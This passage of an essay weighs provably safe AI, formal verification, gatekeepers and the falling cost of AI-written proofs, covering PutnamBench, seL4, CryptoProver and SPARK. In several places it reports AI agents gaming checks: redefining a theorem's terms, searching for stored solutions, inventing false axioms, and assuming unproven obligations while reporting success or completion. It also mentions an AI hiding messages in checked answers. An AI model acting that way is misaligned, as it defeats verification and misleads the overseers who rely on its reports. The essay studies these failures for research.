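Ammann suggested a cautious test that does not require simulating a body. A computer would check whether any protein the sequence encodes could help a virus enter a human cell. She acknowledged that this would also exclude some helpful gene therapies, and that her wider plan for biological defence was beyond current capabilities. The test also misses a danger Dickson had mentioned, that somebody might insert harmful DNA into a cell directly.

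Dickson's third limit was data. Even a perfect model of the body or brain would need initial measurements, and when researchers at Google mapped a millionth of a human brain, the result took up 1.4 petabytes. Ammann replied that a model can be accurate without being exact. It might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which requires much less data. The lorry example supports her reply, since its gatekeeper works without measuring how wet the road is. But that example relies on a range for the brakes, 4 to 8, that is narrow enough to be useful. When a reader asked Ammann for a similar bound on human psychology, the only answer came from another reader, who suggested limiting how many bits of information people receive from the AI.

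The fourth limit was timing. Dickson expected that AI would not help much with modelling and specification until it was superintelligent, which would be too late. Ammann saw ordinary programming assistants as a sign that help could come sooner, because a similar tool could suggest parts of a model or find cases where a specification gives a surprising result. Both views were forecasts, as neither had evidence about models on the scale they were discussing.

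Finally, Dickson asked how anyone would know that a proof described the machine in front of them and not a different one with a hidden defect. A chatbot user has even less chance of knowing which system is running. Ammann proposed cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system. She accepted that people would also have to trust that no one had tampered with the hardware, so much of Dickson's case for physical inspection still holds.

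### One-time costs and designs made for proof

As a comparison, a commenter who knew chip design described how that industry already uses formal verification. Chip makers prove small parts of a design correct and rely on randomised tests for the whole. In one project, the proof for a single division circuit took seven and a half hours of computing. Omohundro answered that the length of the search doesn't affect the validity of the proof. Another commenter added that the computation only had to be done once, and that a hundred such proofs could run in parallel.

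This answer works well for a division circuit, which can stay the same for years and go into many products. It works less well for a system that keeps changing, because small edits can break distant proofs, as the seL4 team found. Parallel proofs also have to fit together.

Omohundro replied more generally that engineers would design systems to be provable. Nobody needs to verify arbitrary programs, so this approach avoids the limit that critics of verification often point out, which is that no method can settle every question about every possible program. Klein and Fisher had also said that proofs are much easier if designers plan for them. The reply works for software, chips and locks, which people design, but not for immune systems, voters or markets, where most of the harms on Dickson's list would occur.

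### The "overrated" talk and the 2025 reply

Zac Hatfield-Dodds made a shorter case in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published on 23 October 2024. He maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing tool with about a million users. He said he liked formal verification but that many papers claimed too much for it.

He argued first that networks with even a few billion parameters are far too large for verification tools. Ammann largely agreed, but replied that the goal of guaranteed-safe AI isn't to get guarantees about large models. Omohundro also agreed that verifying today's language models directly was unlikely to be practical, and pointed to gatekeepers as the alternative.

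Hatfield-Dodds also said that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argued that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs makes them explicit so that others can challenge them. That is an advantage, though the assumptions can still be false.

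His last argument was about competitiveness. He didn't expect software written by hand or by AI to outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so people would keep using networks for those tasks and would still need to make them safe. This is a serious problem for the plan to replace networks with proved code, whose main demonstration was binary addition. It is less of a problem for a gatekeeper, which lets the network keep working. The loss in competitiveness then depends on how many useful actions the gatekeeper has to refuse.

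Ammann's 2025 reply made the framework's scope much clearer. She recommended it for scientifically well-understood, non-chaotic areas, such as power grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended to specify. She also thought proved software and hardware could protect critical infrastructure from rogue AI, even if nobody verified the AI itself.

Stronger guarantees can make an AI less useful. A capable AI might hide a message or a harmful side effect in an answer that passes the check. Ammann proposed proving that the answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit of information. But most useful work, such as writing a program or designing a drug, has many acceptable answers. Ammann allowed for a weaker rule that limits how much choice the AI has, and a reader asked what fraction of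 economically valuable work such proofs could cover. Ammann's essay gave no figure, though the performance penalty depends largely on that fraction.

In a comment on Ammann's essay, Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates cited closed, well-understood systems to argue that the method was feasible, but cited the dangers of very powerful AI to argue that it was important. This is fair, because a safe power grid doesn't show that anyone can contain an AI that writes persuasive text. His claim that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real is less convincing, because the guarantee depends on the world model, and operators use monitoring to find out that the model is wrong. He also called the programme "vaporware". A defender replied that the framework was less than a year old and that ARIA, a British research-funding agency, was paying for projects that would test it.

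### What each side predicted

| Source | Prediction |
|---|---|
| *Provably safe systems*, 2023 | AI may soon routinely prove properties of programs far faster and better than was then possible |
| *Provably safe systems*, 2023 | Verified code can replace powerful networks without a loss of performance |
| Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024 | A system that trains itself to translate mathematics into formal language and prove it may be feasible "in the coming years" |
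| Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024 | Once good specifications and methods exist, verifying each new AI will probably cost much less |
| Omohundro, in the comments on Dickson's essay | Several experts expect AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, which will make many safety applications possible |
| Dickson, 2024 | AI will help with proofs, but major help with models and specifications will come only with superintelligence, if at all |
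| Dickson, 2024 | No DNA synthesisers with proofs of safety and no strong guarantees that drones will never harm people in the near term |
| Hatfield-Dodds, 2024 | Explicit software won't outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best |
| Ammann, 2025 | AI assistants for writing formal world models will arrive soon |

None of these critics argued that proofs would stay hard to produce. Dickson expected AI to make proving easier, and Hatfield-Dodds broadly supported using it to build verified software. By early 2025, Ammann reported that provers had gone from solving 26% to 63% of the problems in miniF2F, a standard set of formal mathematics problems, within a year. In a later talk, also titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark reported that AI's success rate at proving existing programs correct had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. When the AI had to write both the program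 and the proof, it succeeded on 27% of tasks in Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny. These figures are relevant to the predictions about proving but not to Dickson's doubts about specifications, because people supplied the specifications in these tests.

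## How language models came to write formal proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan depended on AI learning to find formal proofs much faster than people, which happened in mathematics within three years. Mathematics is a good place to see how the method works and what it costs, because provers have a longer record there than in software and people already agreed on what many of the theorems meant.

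### From a statement to an accepted proof

A language-model prover starts with a formal statement, usually written by someone else. *PutnamBench* (Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues, 2024) translates hundreds of problems from the Putnam competition, a North American mathematics contest for undergraduates, into Lean and two other proof assistants. One of the easiest is to prove that every product of two whole numbers greater than 1 equals *xy* + *xz* + *yz* + 1 for some positive whole numbers *x*, *y* and *z*.

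The model then proposes a proof. OpenAI's GPT-4o chose *x* = *a* − 1, *y* = *b* − 1 and *z* = 1, which works because

(*a* − 1)(*b* − 1) + (*a* − 1) + (*b* − 1) + 1 = *ab*

The model left the rest to Lean's automated tools, which confirmed that the three numbers are positive and that the two sides are equal. If the model had chosen *x* = *a* instead, the left side would have come to *ab* + *b*, and Lean would have rejected the proof with an error message about the equation it couldn't prove. The surplus *b* is a useful hint for the next attempt.

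Harder theorems need many such corrections. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal et al., 2026) describes a simple program that keeps a model working on one theorem. The model edits a file, and after every edit Lean returns the errors and a list of what remains to be proved. The model can also search Lean's library for useful results or test part of a proof separately. When the model submits the file, a separate program checks the proof against the original statement. If the check fails, another model call summarizes what has been proved and what went wrong, and the next round starts from that summary. One successful attempt took 1,123 rounds, and another produced a proof of 7,124 lines.

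A prover can also try several approaches at once. In Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues' *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026), a model creates copies of itself to try different strategies or prove intermediate results. Each copy returns only its findings, so its failed attempts don't use up the main model's limited working context. The hardest proofs used more than 300 copies.

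### Why an unreliable model is good enough

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a certain theorem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99^*n*

which is over 99% for 500 attempts. Without a checker, somebody would have to find about five good proofs among 495 bad ones, many of which might look convincing. A proof assistant sorts them automatically. Repetition doesn't help if the model has no chance of finding the proof, and real attempts often fail for the same reason, so the formula is optimistic. That is why provers also repair and search.

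The method requires a strict checker, because a model that makes hundreds of attempts may come across a way to cheat. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) gives the example of a theorem about the greatest element of a set, which must belong to the set and be at least as large as everything else in it. If a submission redefines "greatest" to mean only "belongs to the set", the theorem looks unchanged but becomes much easier to prove. Lwin's system rejects such redefinitions and has a second model review every proof that passes the automatic checks. Moalla and colleagues saw models search the computer for stored solutions with a tool meant for testing Lean code, though the computer held none.

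Automatic checking also makes it possible to train better provers. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes the rewarded kinds of attempt more likely. A prover can be rewarded whenever the proof assistant accepts its proof. The improved model then solves some of the theorems it had failed on, giving it more proofs to learn from. This needs many formal statements but no human proofs of them. Ganguly and colleagues point out that a model rewarded for passing software tests may learn to exploit the tests. Proofs leave less room for this, but the reward is still only as good as the statement, and the prover learns nothing from a theorem it never settles.

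### From GPT-f to a solved benchmark

In 2020, Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI introduced GPT-f, which proposed one proof step at a time while a search procedure chose which partial proof to continue. By 2023, other researchers had models that wrote a whole proof and repaired it after an error. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combined reinforcement learning with search and in 2024 reached the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students.

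PutnamBench shows how quickly provers improved after that. When it came out in 2024, all the methods that Tsoukalas and colleagues tried solved less than 1% of the problems between them. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reproduces the leaderboard for the 672 problems in Lean as it stood in January 2026, including these entries:

| System | Problems solved | Budget per problem |
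|---|---|---|
| Self-play Theorem Prover | 8 | 3,200 attempts |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 47 | 1,024 attempts |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 86 | 184 attempts |
| Hilbert | 462 | 1,840 attempts on average |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 581 | 10 days on an Nvidia H20 chip |
| Aleph Prover | 668 | $68 on average |

Ganguly and colleagues report that the top score on the live leaderboard had reached 100% by October 2026. Their system proved 669 of the 672 problems. Lwin's system proved all 672 at an average of $4.72 each, including review. Moalla and colleagues' system proved 670 in single runs, and the other two after the formal statements of those problems were corrected. *Maestro* (2026) reports scores between 663 and 669 with four different models. Many Putnam problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, and Lwin used the easier version of the benchmark, which supplies the answer. But the leaderboard also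 shows 100% for the harder version.

Models may have seen ordinary solutions to old competition problems during training. Ganguly and colleagues can't rule this out for their system, though it would not make an accepted proof any less correct. More recent problems are a better test of ability, and their system and the one built by Moalla and colleagues each solved all six from the 2026 Olympiad. Provers still fail fairly often on harder material. The Moalla system proved 78 of 100 sampled research conjectures that mathematicians had already settled, and 14 of 23 theorems at the level of a doctoral qualifying exam. It also settled eight of 236 targets listed as open.

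Several of these systems use general-purpose models with no special training in proof. Moalla and colleagues ran their simple program on the same inexpensive model as Goedel-Architect, a more elaborate system. With one long attempt per problem, their program solved 598 of the Putnam problems at an estimated $1.08 each, while Goedel-Architect had solved 597 at $1.47 with the best of four attempts. So a developer who wants formal proofs may no longer need to build a specialised prover, and any improvement in general models can make proofs cheaper.

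### The large formalisations of 2026

Competition proofs are short compared with the half-metre stack of paper for seL4. In 2026, AI companies moved on to much larger projects. Some formalise proofs that people already understand. Mathematicians had expected the formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s, to take years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of copies of its model Claude did it in 11 days. They proved 30,300 intermediate theorems and used 29,500 of them in the final proof. The result is 13 million lines long.

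People sometimes do an important part of the work. For theorems on the densest packing of spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions, a team of mathematicians had been writing a detailed plan and translating it into Lean since 2024. EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* reports that an AI called Gauss then helped finish the 8-dimensional case in five days and the 24-dimensional case, a proof of more than 200,000 lines, in two weeks, not counting the earlier human work.

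Other projects find a new proof and formalise it. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that it can, if a smooth external force acts on the fluid. Around 10,000 agents (copies of a model working together) found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to formalise and verify it in Lean. The agents built on years of human work, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* credits the strategy to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

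OpenAI published the proof in September 2026 and said it did not intend to claim the prize. The Lean code and the written paper do not fully match, which raises a question about the specification. Any official recognition will take time because the Clay Institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

The Stacks Project is a reference work on algebraic geometry and related fields that mathematicians have been writing since 2005. Late in 2026, the company Axiom Math announced that its agents had translated it into Lean. Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, reports that roughly 7,654 pages became about 16 million lines. Mathlib, the shared library that Lean users had built over years, has a little over 2 million. The figure for the translation's size comes from the company, and Mehta reports no independent check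 and doesn't say how long the work took or what it cost.

The largest case has had the most outside scrutiny. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks, and it runs to about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified that the statement and the proof were correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They used several independent checkers, two of which come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. Two of the checkers took less than a thousandth of the time spent finding the proof, at about 28 minutes and 3 minutes according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*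 (2026), a Japanese news page.

Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) adds that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors. The proof is therefore very likely correct, but nobody yet understands all of it, including, as he admits, Alpöge. As of December, the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award him the prize. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the institute's president as saying that the rules date from "a pre-AI era". Mathematicians accepted the proof within a day, contrary to what De Millo and colleagues expected of unread proofs, but many still want an explanation of why the theorem is true.

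### Did the cost fall ten-thousandfold?

The best-known estimate of the saving comes from John D. Cook, in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*. He starts from a 2005 rule of thumb by the proof-assistant researchers Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk, that it takes about one working week of 40 hours to formalise a page of an undergraduate textbook. Cook supposes that a page of a research article takes 20 times as much work. For OpenAI's 166-page paper, this gives

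40 × 20 × 166 = 132,800 person-hours

At 220 eight-hour days a year, that is about 75 person-years, more than three times what the seL4 team spent on its kernel and correctness proof. OpenAI's system took 17 hours, a ratio of about 7,800 to 1, and Cook concludes that the time required fell by four orders of magnitude.

He assumes the factor of 20 and offers no measurement to support it. A large factor is plausible, because research papers are denser than textbooks and rely on more results that nobody has formalised. If a research page took no more work than a textbook page, the human total would be 6,640 hours and the ratio about 390. The rule of thumb is also older than Lean, and better libraries may have made the work faster for people too.

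The larger problem is that Cook divides hours of human labour by elapsed hours. OpenAI didn't say how many agents worked on the Lean proof. If there were 100, they worked 1,700 agent-hours, and the ratio falls to 78. If there were 10,000, as in the search for the original proof, they worked more hours than Cook's mathematicians would have.

An agent-hour may be far cheaper than an hour of a mathematician's time, so comparing costs requires prices. Cook's ratio is correct as a ratio of costs only if the whole system costs as much to run for an hour as one mathematician does. At $100 an hour for both, for example, people would have cost $13.3 million and the Lean step $1,700. If the Lean step cost $100,000 instead, the cost would have fallen by a factor of 133. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the computing cost several million dollars, but that estimate includes no separate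 figure for the Lean step. The published facts are therefore not enough to tell whether the cost fell by a factor of ten thousand, a hundred or less.

The case for a gain in speed is much stronger. OpenAI had its Lean proof in less than a day. Even if 100 specialists could divide the work perfectly, 132,800 person-hours would take them about 33 weeks. Without the factor of 20, they would still need more than a week and a half. Few projects could find 100 people with the right skills.

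PutnamBench gives better evidence about cost because researchers have priced the same theorems repeatedly. The average cost per solution, for a nearly complete set, fell by a factor of about 14, from $68 in January 2026 to $4.72 in October, though the two systems may count costs differently. Moalla and colleagues make a cleaner comparison because they ran different models in the same program. One model needed a spending limit of $25 per problem to solve 66 of the 100 settled research conjectures, and a later one needed less than $9 to solve as many. Although these changes are measured, they are much smaller than Cook's.

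### What theorems leave out

For mathematics, these results refute most of the speed claim. Once somebody has stated a theorem, a machine can often prove it in hours, and large formalisations that would have taken specialists years now take days or weeks. The results also weaken the cost claim, because writing the proof no longer takes much expert time. But the ratio that matters for competition needs both *P*, the cost of a proof, and *B*. Mathematics gives figures only for *P*, because a theorem has no unproved version competing with it on the market.

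There is less evidence about maintenance, because a theorem doesn't change after release as the payroll and operating-system code in earlier examples did. Formal libraries still need upkeep, and Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that new versions of Lean used to break proofs written for older ones. The Stacks Project could become a useful test, since its 16 million lines will have to be updated to match a text that mathematicians are still revising.

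Mathematics also can't test the claim about the performance penalty, because a theorem has no performance to lose. The claim about learned components is unaffected too, because none of these theorems is about how a trained network behaves.

The specification claim is a partial exception, because mathematicians have had to write specifications too. Their task was easier than alignment researchers', since the Riemann Hypothesis was already in Mathlib in a form that experts accepted, and the checkers could compare Alpöge's theorem with it. Even so, formal statements of well-understood problems have contained mistakes. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) reports that the company's system found errors in 28 of the 672 PutnamBench statements, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted all the corrections. Moalla and colleagues' prover disproved a formal version of the Poincaré conjecture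 because the statement left out a condition. Fast provers can expose such mistakes, but somebody has to know what the statement was supposed to mean.

Success in mathematics may not carry over fully to software, even on speed and cost. Ganguly and colleagues' prover, which solved 669 Putnam problems, left 943 of 1,997 statements about small programs unresolved when given 30 minutes to prove each one.

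## What verified software costs when models write the proofs

Researchers often test provers for software on seL4, whose team recorded what the human proof cost. They take a theorem from the project, delete its human-written proof and ask a model for a new one, which Isabelle checks. Published success rates have risen from 27% to 78%, but the studies used different theorems and gave their models different amounts of help.

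### seL4's theorems, proved again

Selene, an early system that used GPT-4, proved 27.06% of its theorems on average in its best configuration. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) reported 51.67% for AutoReal, a small model trained on other seL4 proofs. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), presented at a conference that July, reported up to 77.6%.

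| System | Theorems | Help for the model | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selene | 340, sampled from several parts of the project | All the files on which the theorem depends | 27.06% |
| AutoReal | All 660 in ten files, one for each category of seL4 proof | The definitions and lemmas that the human proof used | 51.67% |
| He and colleagues' search | About 2,800, kept out of the training data | Isabelle's response to every step | 77.6% |

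The system from He and colleagues builds a proof one step at a time. A small model proposes 128 next steps, and Isabelle runs each one and returns the statements that still need a proof. Other tools discard results that repeat earlier ones or have a counterexample. If the search uses up its budget, Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that works without a language model, tries to finish the proof. For one theorem about arithmetic overflow, the model proposed 8,445 steps. Of these, 44% led to duplicates, and 52% of the rest led to false statements.

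The three success rates don't form a trend, because the theorems differ so much in difficulty. According to He and colleagues, Selene's sample contained only theorems with human proofs of one to five lines. When they ran Selene's method on their own theorems, it proved 5.6%, so the methods improved by more than the gap between the published rates. But Sledgehammer alone proved 40.3% of the same theorems, so older automation could already prove more than half of the 77.6%.

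Success rates also count a theorem with a one-line proof as much as one with a fifty-line proof. The seL4 team had found that working time grew in proportion to the length of a proof, so the share of proof lines is a better guide to the labour saved than the share of theorems. He and colleagues' system proved theorems that account for only 36.2% of the lines in the human proofs, compared with 15.0% for Sledgehammer. Their system proved about a fifth of the 393 theorems with human proofs of more than ten lines.

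He and colleagues estimate, more favourably, that their system would save 79.8% of the effort of writing proofs if people and AI worked together. To get this figure, they gave the system the beginning of each human proof and asked it to complete the rest. The average again gives every theorem equal weight, and most of it comes from theorems that the system could prove with no help. Giving it the first half of each proof raised its success rate only from 77.6% to 79.2%. Even with the first 90%, it failed to complete 14% of the proofs.

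In all these experiments, people had already written the theorems and the supporting lemmas. Zhang and colleagues tested AutoReal on 105 theorems with and without the lemmas and definitions from the human proofs. It proved 57 with them and 24 without. A team verifying a new kernel has no existing proof to draw on. It has to work out which invariants hold and which intermediate results will be useful, and re-proving experiments leave out that work.

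Both studies used models small enough to run on a laboratory's own machines, so their results may understate what larger models can do. He and colleagues tried Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 on one theorem that a person can prove in three steps. Both failed, even after several rounds of correction, because they misused seL4's specialised proof commands and cited lemmas that don't exist. But the trial was brief, and agents can now work on a proof for hours and search the project's files. When He and colleagues used commercial models in their own search, the cost was about $4.10 per theorem. At that price, one attempt at each of the 29,125 theorems in their dataset would cost about $120,000. That is cheap compared with the 11 person-years that the seL4-specific proofs took, but most of the long proofs would remain unfinished.

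### Signal's cryptography in half a day

*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI system, CryptoProver, verified curve25519-dalek, a library that the encrypted messaging app Signal uses for some of its cryptographic arithmetic. Inc. Russia reported that the verification took half a day and less than $500, for a task that had taken three people five months. However, it said the tool had verified Signal's protocol, by which two phones agree on keys and exchange messages, and CryptoProver did not verify that.

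Before CryptoProver's agent started, people had written a contract for each of the library's public functions, stating what must be true before the function runs and what it guarantees afterwards. They had also supplied the mathematical definitions, a library of trusted facts that included 48 axioms (statements accepted without proof), and the order in which to work through the parts. The agent, running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, then wrote the intermediate specifications and all the proofs connecting the contracts to the existing code. The run took 11.4 hours and cost $466.99. The result was about half the length of an earlier human proof and had a substantially different structure, so the agent had not simply reproduced it.

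An earlier version of the system had cost $1,452 and produced an unreliable result. The agent reported settling 97.1% of the library's proof obligations, the separate statements the verification tool must establish. When Sun and colleagues audited the result, they found that 11 of the proofs relied on axioms the agent had invented, ten of which were false. One was that any string of bytes is the compressed form of any point on the curve. The prompt prohibited adding axioms, but no software enforced the rule.

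Sun and colleagues responded with eight automatic checks, which among other things reject new axioms, altered specifications and proofs that break other parts of the library. They also ran the same model without these checks and the tools around them. That run stopped after 7.4 hours and $1,117, and the model reported that it had finished, but seven errors remained. The low price of $467 therefore depends on carefully built software around the model, and it doesn't include the work of building that software.

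The saving in human labour is also uncertain. The original developers' five months is calendar time, not hours worked, and CryptoProver started with some material that their project had produced. Sun and colleagues say the two figures are not directly comparable. They expect a large reduction in human effort but did not measure one. In a second test, they wrote a specification for chacha20, an encryption library that nobody had verified before, and their system proved the code correct in 15 minutes for $4.14. They picked this library partly because it was small.

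In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a much larger result for Signal itself. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that a team of people and AI agents verified the app's core cryptographic code in four weeks. People reviewed every specification, and agents wrote more than six million lines of Lean. As a test, the researchers put two old bugs back into a copy of the code, and the system proved that each bug made the code insecure.

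Unlike the seL4 team's first proof, which assumed the compiler was correct, DeepMind's proof covers the compiled program. *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that 1.2 million lines deal with the protocol's mathematics and 5.3 million with individual machine instructions. The agents flagged 1% of the codebase for human review. If that means 1% of the Lean files, experts would have about 65,000 lines to read.

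This project is good evidence for speed but provides little evidence about cost. DeepMind did not disclose what it spent, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, which relays a report by Ars Technica. The proof leaves out most of the app, and earlier verification work by the Signal Foundation made the project faster.

### What 49,280 proof obligations established

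CryptoProver worked on finished code, whereas in *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had agents write the code and the proofs together. Philipp, who works for the German security company secunet, used SPARK, a form of the programming language Ada designed for verification. SPARK's checker, GNATprove, turns a program into proof obligations and passes them to automatic solvers. The agents wrote code and contracts, ran the checker, read the problems it reported and tried again. Philipp gave general directions and reviewed the results, but wrote no code or proofs himself.

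GNATprove settled all 49,280 obligations for 77,700 lines of software, which included encryption, secure network connections and a chat client. Many of these obligations are much weaker than seL4's theorem. For much of the collection, they establish only the absence of run-time errors. A program checked this way never overflows a number, reads outside an array or uses data before setting it, but it may still compute the wrong answer.

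| Software | What GNATprove established |
|---|---|
| Standard hash functions, AES encryption, X25519 key exchange | The code computes the specified function |
| Certificate authority | Correct parsing of its inputs; no run-time errors in the parts that handle signatures |
| Encryption and signature schemes meant to resist quantum computers | No run-time errors, plus one property of one signature scheme |
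| IKEv2, TLS and SSH network connections | No run-time errors |
| Hash map, 1,800 lines written by a person | The code behaves as its specification requires |

Software for network connections makes up a third of the collection, and no proof shows that any of it follows its protocol or keeps data secret. A tenth of the proof obligations come from the hash map, which an agent didn't write.

Philipp's claim that supervision cost 20 to 40 times less than verification by hand depends on a single program, FrodoKEM, a scheme for exchanging keys. A junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 hours, to write a comparable version and prove it free of run-time errors. The agent's version took about six hours of supervision:

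240 / 6 = 40

Counting the time spent reviewing the result and teaching the agent to use SPARK lowers the ratio to about 20. Philipp calls the comparison illustrative. It covers both writing the code and proving it, so it can't show how much of the saving came from faster proving.

Philipp recorded the effort for three projects, and each had a serious problem that GNATprove did not detect. Published test cases revealed that a function in FrodoKEM encoded messages correctly only for the smallest version of the scheme. The agent's SSH software combined the ingredients of each key in the wrong order, which came to light only when the first encrypted message failed in a trial with independent software. While working on ML-KEM, another key-exchange scheme, the agent couldn't prove some obligations, so it set GNATprove to assume them and reported success. Human review caught this. A developer who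 wants dependable software therefore has to pay for tests and review as well as the proofs.

### Measured time and estimated savings

A presentation on the Lean website describes a project with much closer human involvement. Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist, verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for blockchain programs. A borrow checker rejects programs that could misuse references to data, perhaps by changing data that another part of the program is still reading. The proof took 39,000 lines of Lean. Claude repaired broken proofs, applied established patterns to new cases and handled routine steps, but new proof strategies needed human insight. Reasoning about function calls, for example, took two days.

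Sergey finished in 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. At 21 working days a month, that is about four to five times faster. The speedup is smaller than the others, but here the time includes the human work of deciding how the proof should go. Sergey has since become chief scientist of &Truth, a start-up that raised $70 million to automate verification. Sun has also joined the company.

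| Project | With AI | Without AI | Where the second figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues' proof of curve25519-dalek | 11.4 hours of computing and $467 | Five months, three people | Developers' report of calendar time |
| Philipp's FrodoKEM | 6 hours of supervision | Six weeks | One junior developer's comparable program |
| Move borrow checker | 27 working days | Five to six months | Estimate |
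| DeepMind's Signal proof | Four weeks | Years | General remark about such projects |

These comparisons leave little doubt that proofs now take far less time, although none is a controlled experiment in which similar teams do the same task with and without AI. Even the project that saved the least time took little more than a month instead of half a year, and its proof needed constant expert attention. The size of the cost saving is less certain, because the projects that recorded both price and human time covered small programs or limited properties.

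### Repairing old proofs

Proof maintenance is easiest when only the proof tool has changed, since the code and the theorem stay the same. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) describes a proof he wrote in SPARK about seven years earlier for code that moves data in memory. The code was still correct, but the latest version of the prover didn't accept the proof. He expected the repair to take several days and had put it off for years. In May 2026 he reported that an agent had done it in about an hour, with a few high-level hints. At his request, the agent then simplified the proof, which reduced the time limit the prover needed from 600 seconds to 120.

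Ochem chose the example himself, and he is the chief product officer of AdaCore, which sells the SPARK tools. The example was also favourable because his original code contained many notes, which the prover could check, on why each step was correct. The agent would have less to work with in a proof without them.

Porting *CompCert*, the verified C compiler, from Rocq to Lean was a larger change and took longer. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that parallel coding agents did it in six weeks. Agents can also repair proofs as part of routine work. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes written instructions for agents on fixing proofs after an update to Aeneas, which translates Rust programs into Lean.

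There is less evidence about changes to the code itself. Microsoft engineers are using Lean to verify SymCrypt, the company's main cryptographic library, while they continue to optimise it for particular processors. The proofs adapt to these changes, according to the Lean presentation, but it gives no figures for the effort involved. Proofs that adapt in this way would be an advance on 2014, when the seL4 team left some optimisations out of the verified kernel because the gains didn't justify new proofs.

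In five cases during Sun and colleagues' first run, the agent finished a proof in one part of the library but broke proofs in others, much as edits to seL4 did. A later run repaired all five in about 12 minutes for $4. However, the agent had changed only proofs, not code. A new feature changes the code and can make an invariant false, and someone then has to find a replacement.

Cheap proofs also let developers discard an old proof and write a new one, an option the seL4 team didn't have. If all the proofs for a library can be written in half a day for $467, a developer never needs to spend more than that on repairing them, provided that the contracts and definitions still apply. The most laborious set of changes to seL4 took 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify. Half a day is still too slow for software that changes several times a day, though, and a full run of GNATprove on Philipp's collection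 takes hours even when nothing needs repair.

These projects don't test the maintenance claim over many revisions. Sun and colleagues call it a pressing open question whether their generated proofs will remain maintainable as the library evolves. Inc. Russia reports that Apple has verified its cryptographic library but still updates it conservatively because audits take so long.

### Nine to one

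All these savings concern *P*, the cost of a proof, and not *B*, the cost of building the system without one. seL4 took about 20 person-years to prove and 2.2 to write, which makes the proof about nine times as expensive as the code. If AI makes proofs *p* times cheaper and code *c* times cheaper, the ratio of proved to unproved cost becomes

1 + 9.1 × (*c*/*p*)

The table applies some invented savings to seL4, at 220 working days a year.

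| Proofs cheaper by | Code cheaper by | Proof (person-days) | Code (person-days) | Proved cost ÷ unproved cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | No change | 4,400 | 484 | 10.1 |
| 30 times | 30 times | 147 | 16 | 10.1 |
| 30 times | 5 times | 147 | 97 | 2.5 |
| 30 times | 100 times | 147 | 5 | 31.3 |
| 300 times | 30 times | 15 | 16 | 1.9 |

If the labor needed for code and proof both fell by a factor of 30, a kernel with a proof would take 163 person-days instead of 22 person-years, but a rival who skipped the proof would still need only a tenth as much labor. For the proof to add only 10% to the labor of writing the code, proof labor would have to fall by a factor of 91 if coding labor stayed the same, and by a factor of 910 if coding labor fell by a factor of ten.

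AI has made code faster to write. Jarred Sumner's port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, reportedly covered 535,496 lines in 11 days, or nearly 49,000 lines a day, with no formal proof. At this pace, even a short delay for a proof is a large share of the total time. The seL4 proof took another 20 months after the code was finished, which less than doubled the time to a verified release. If proving the Bun port took one month after the code was finished, the total time would be almost four times as long.

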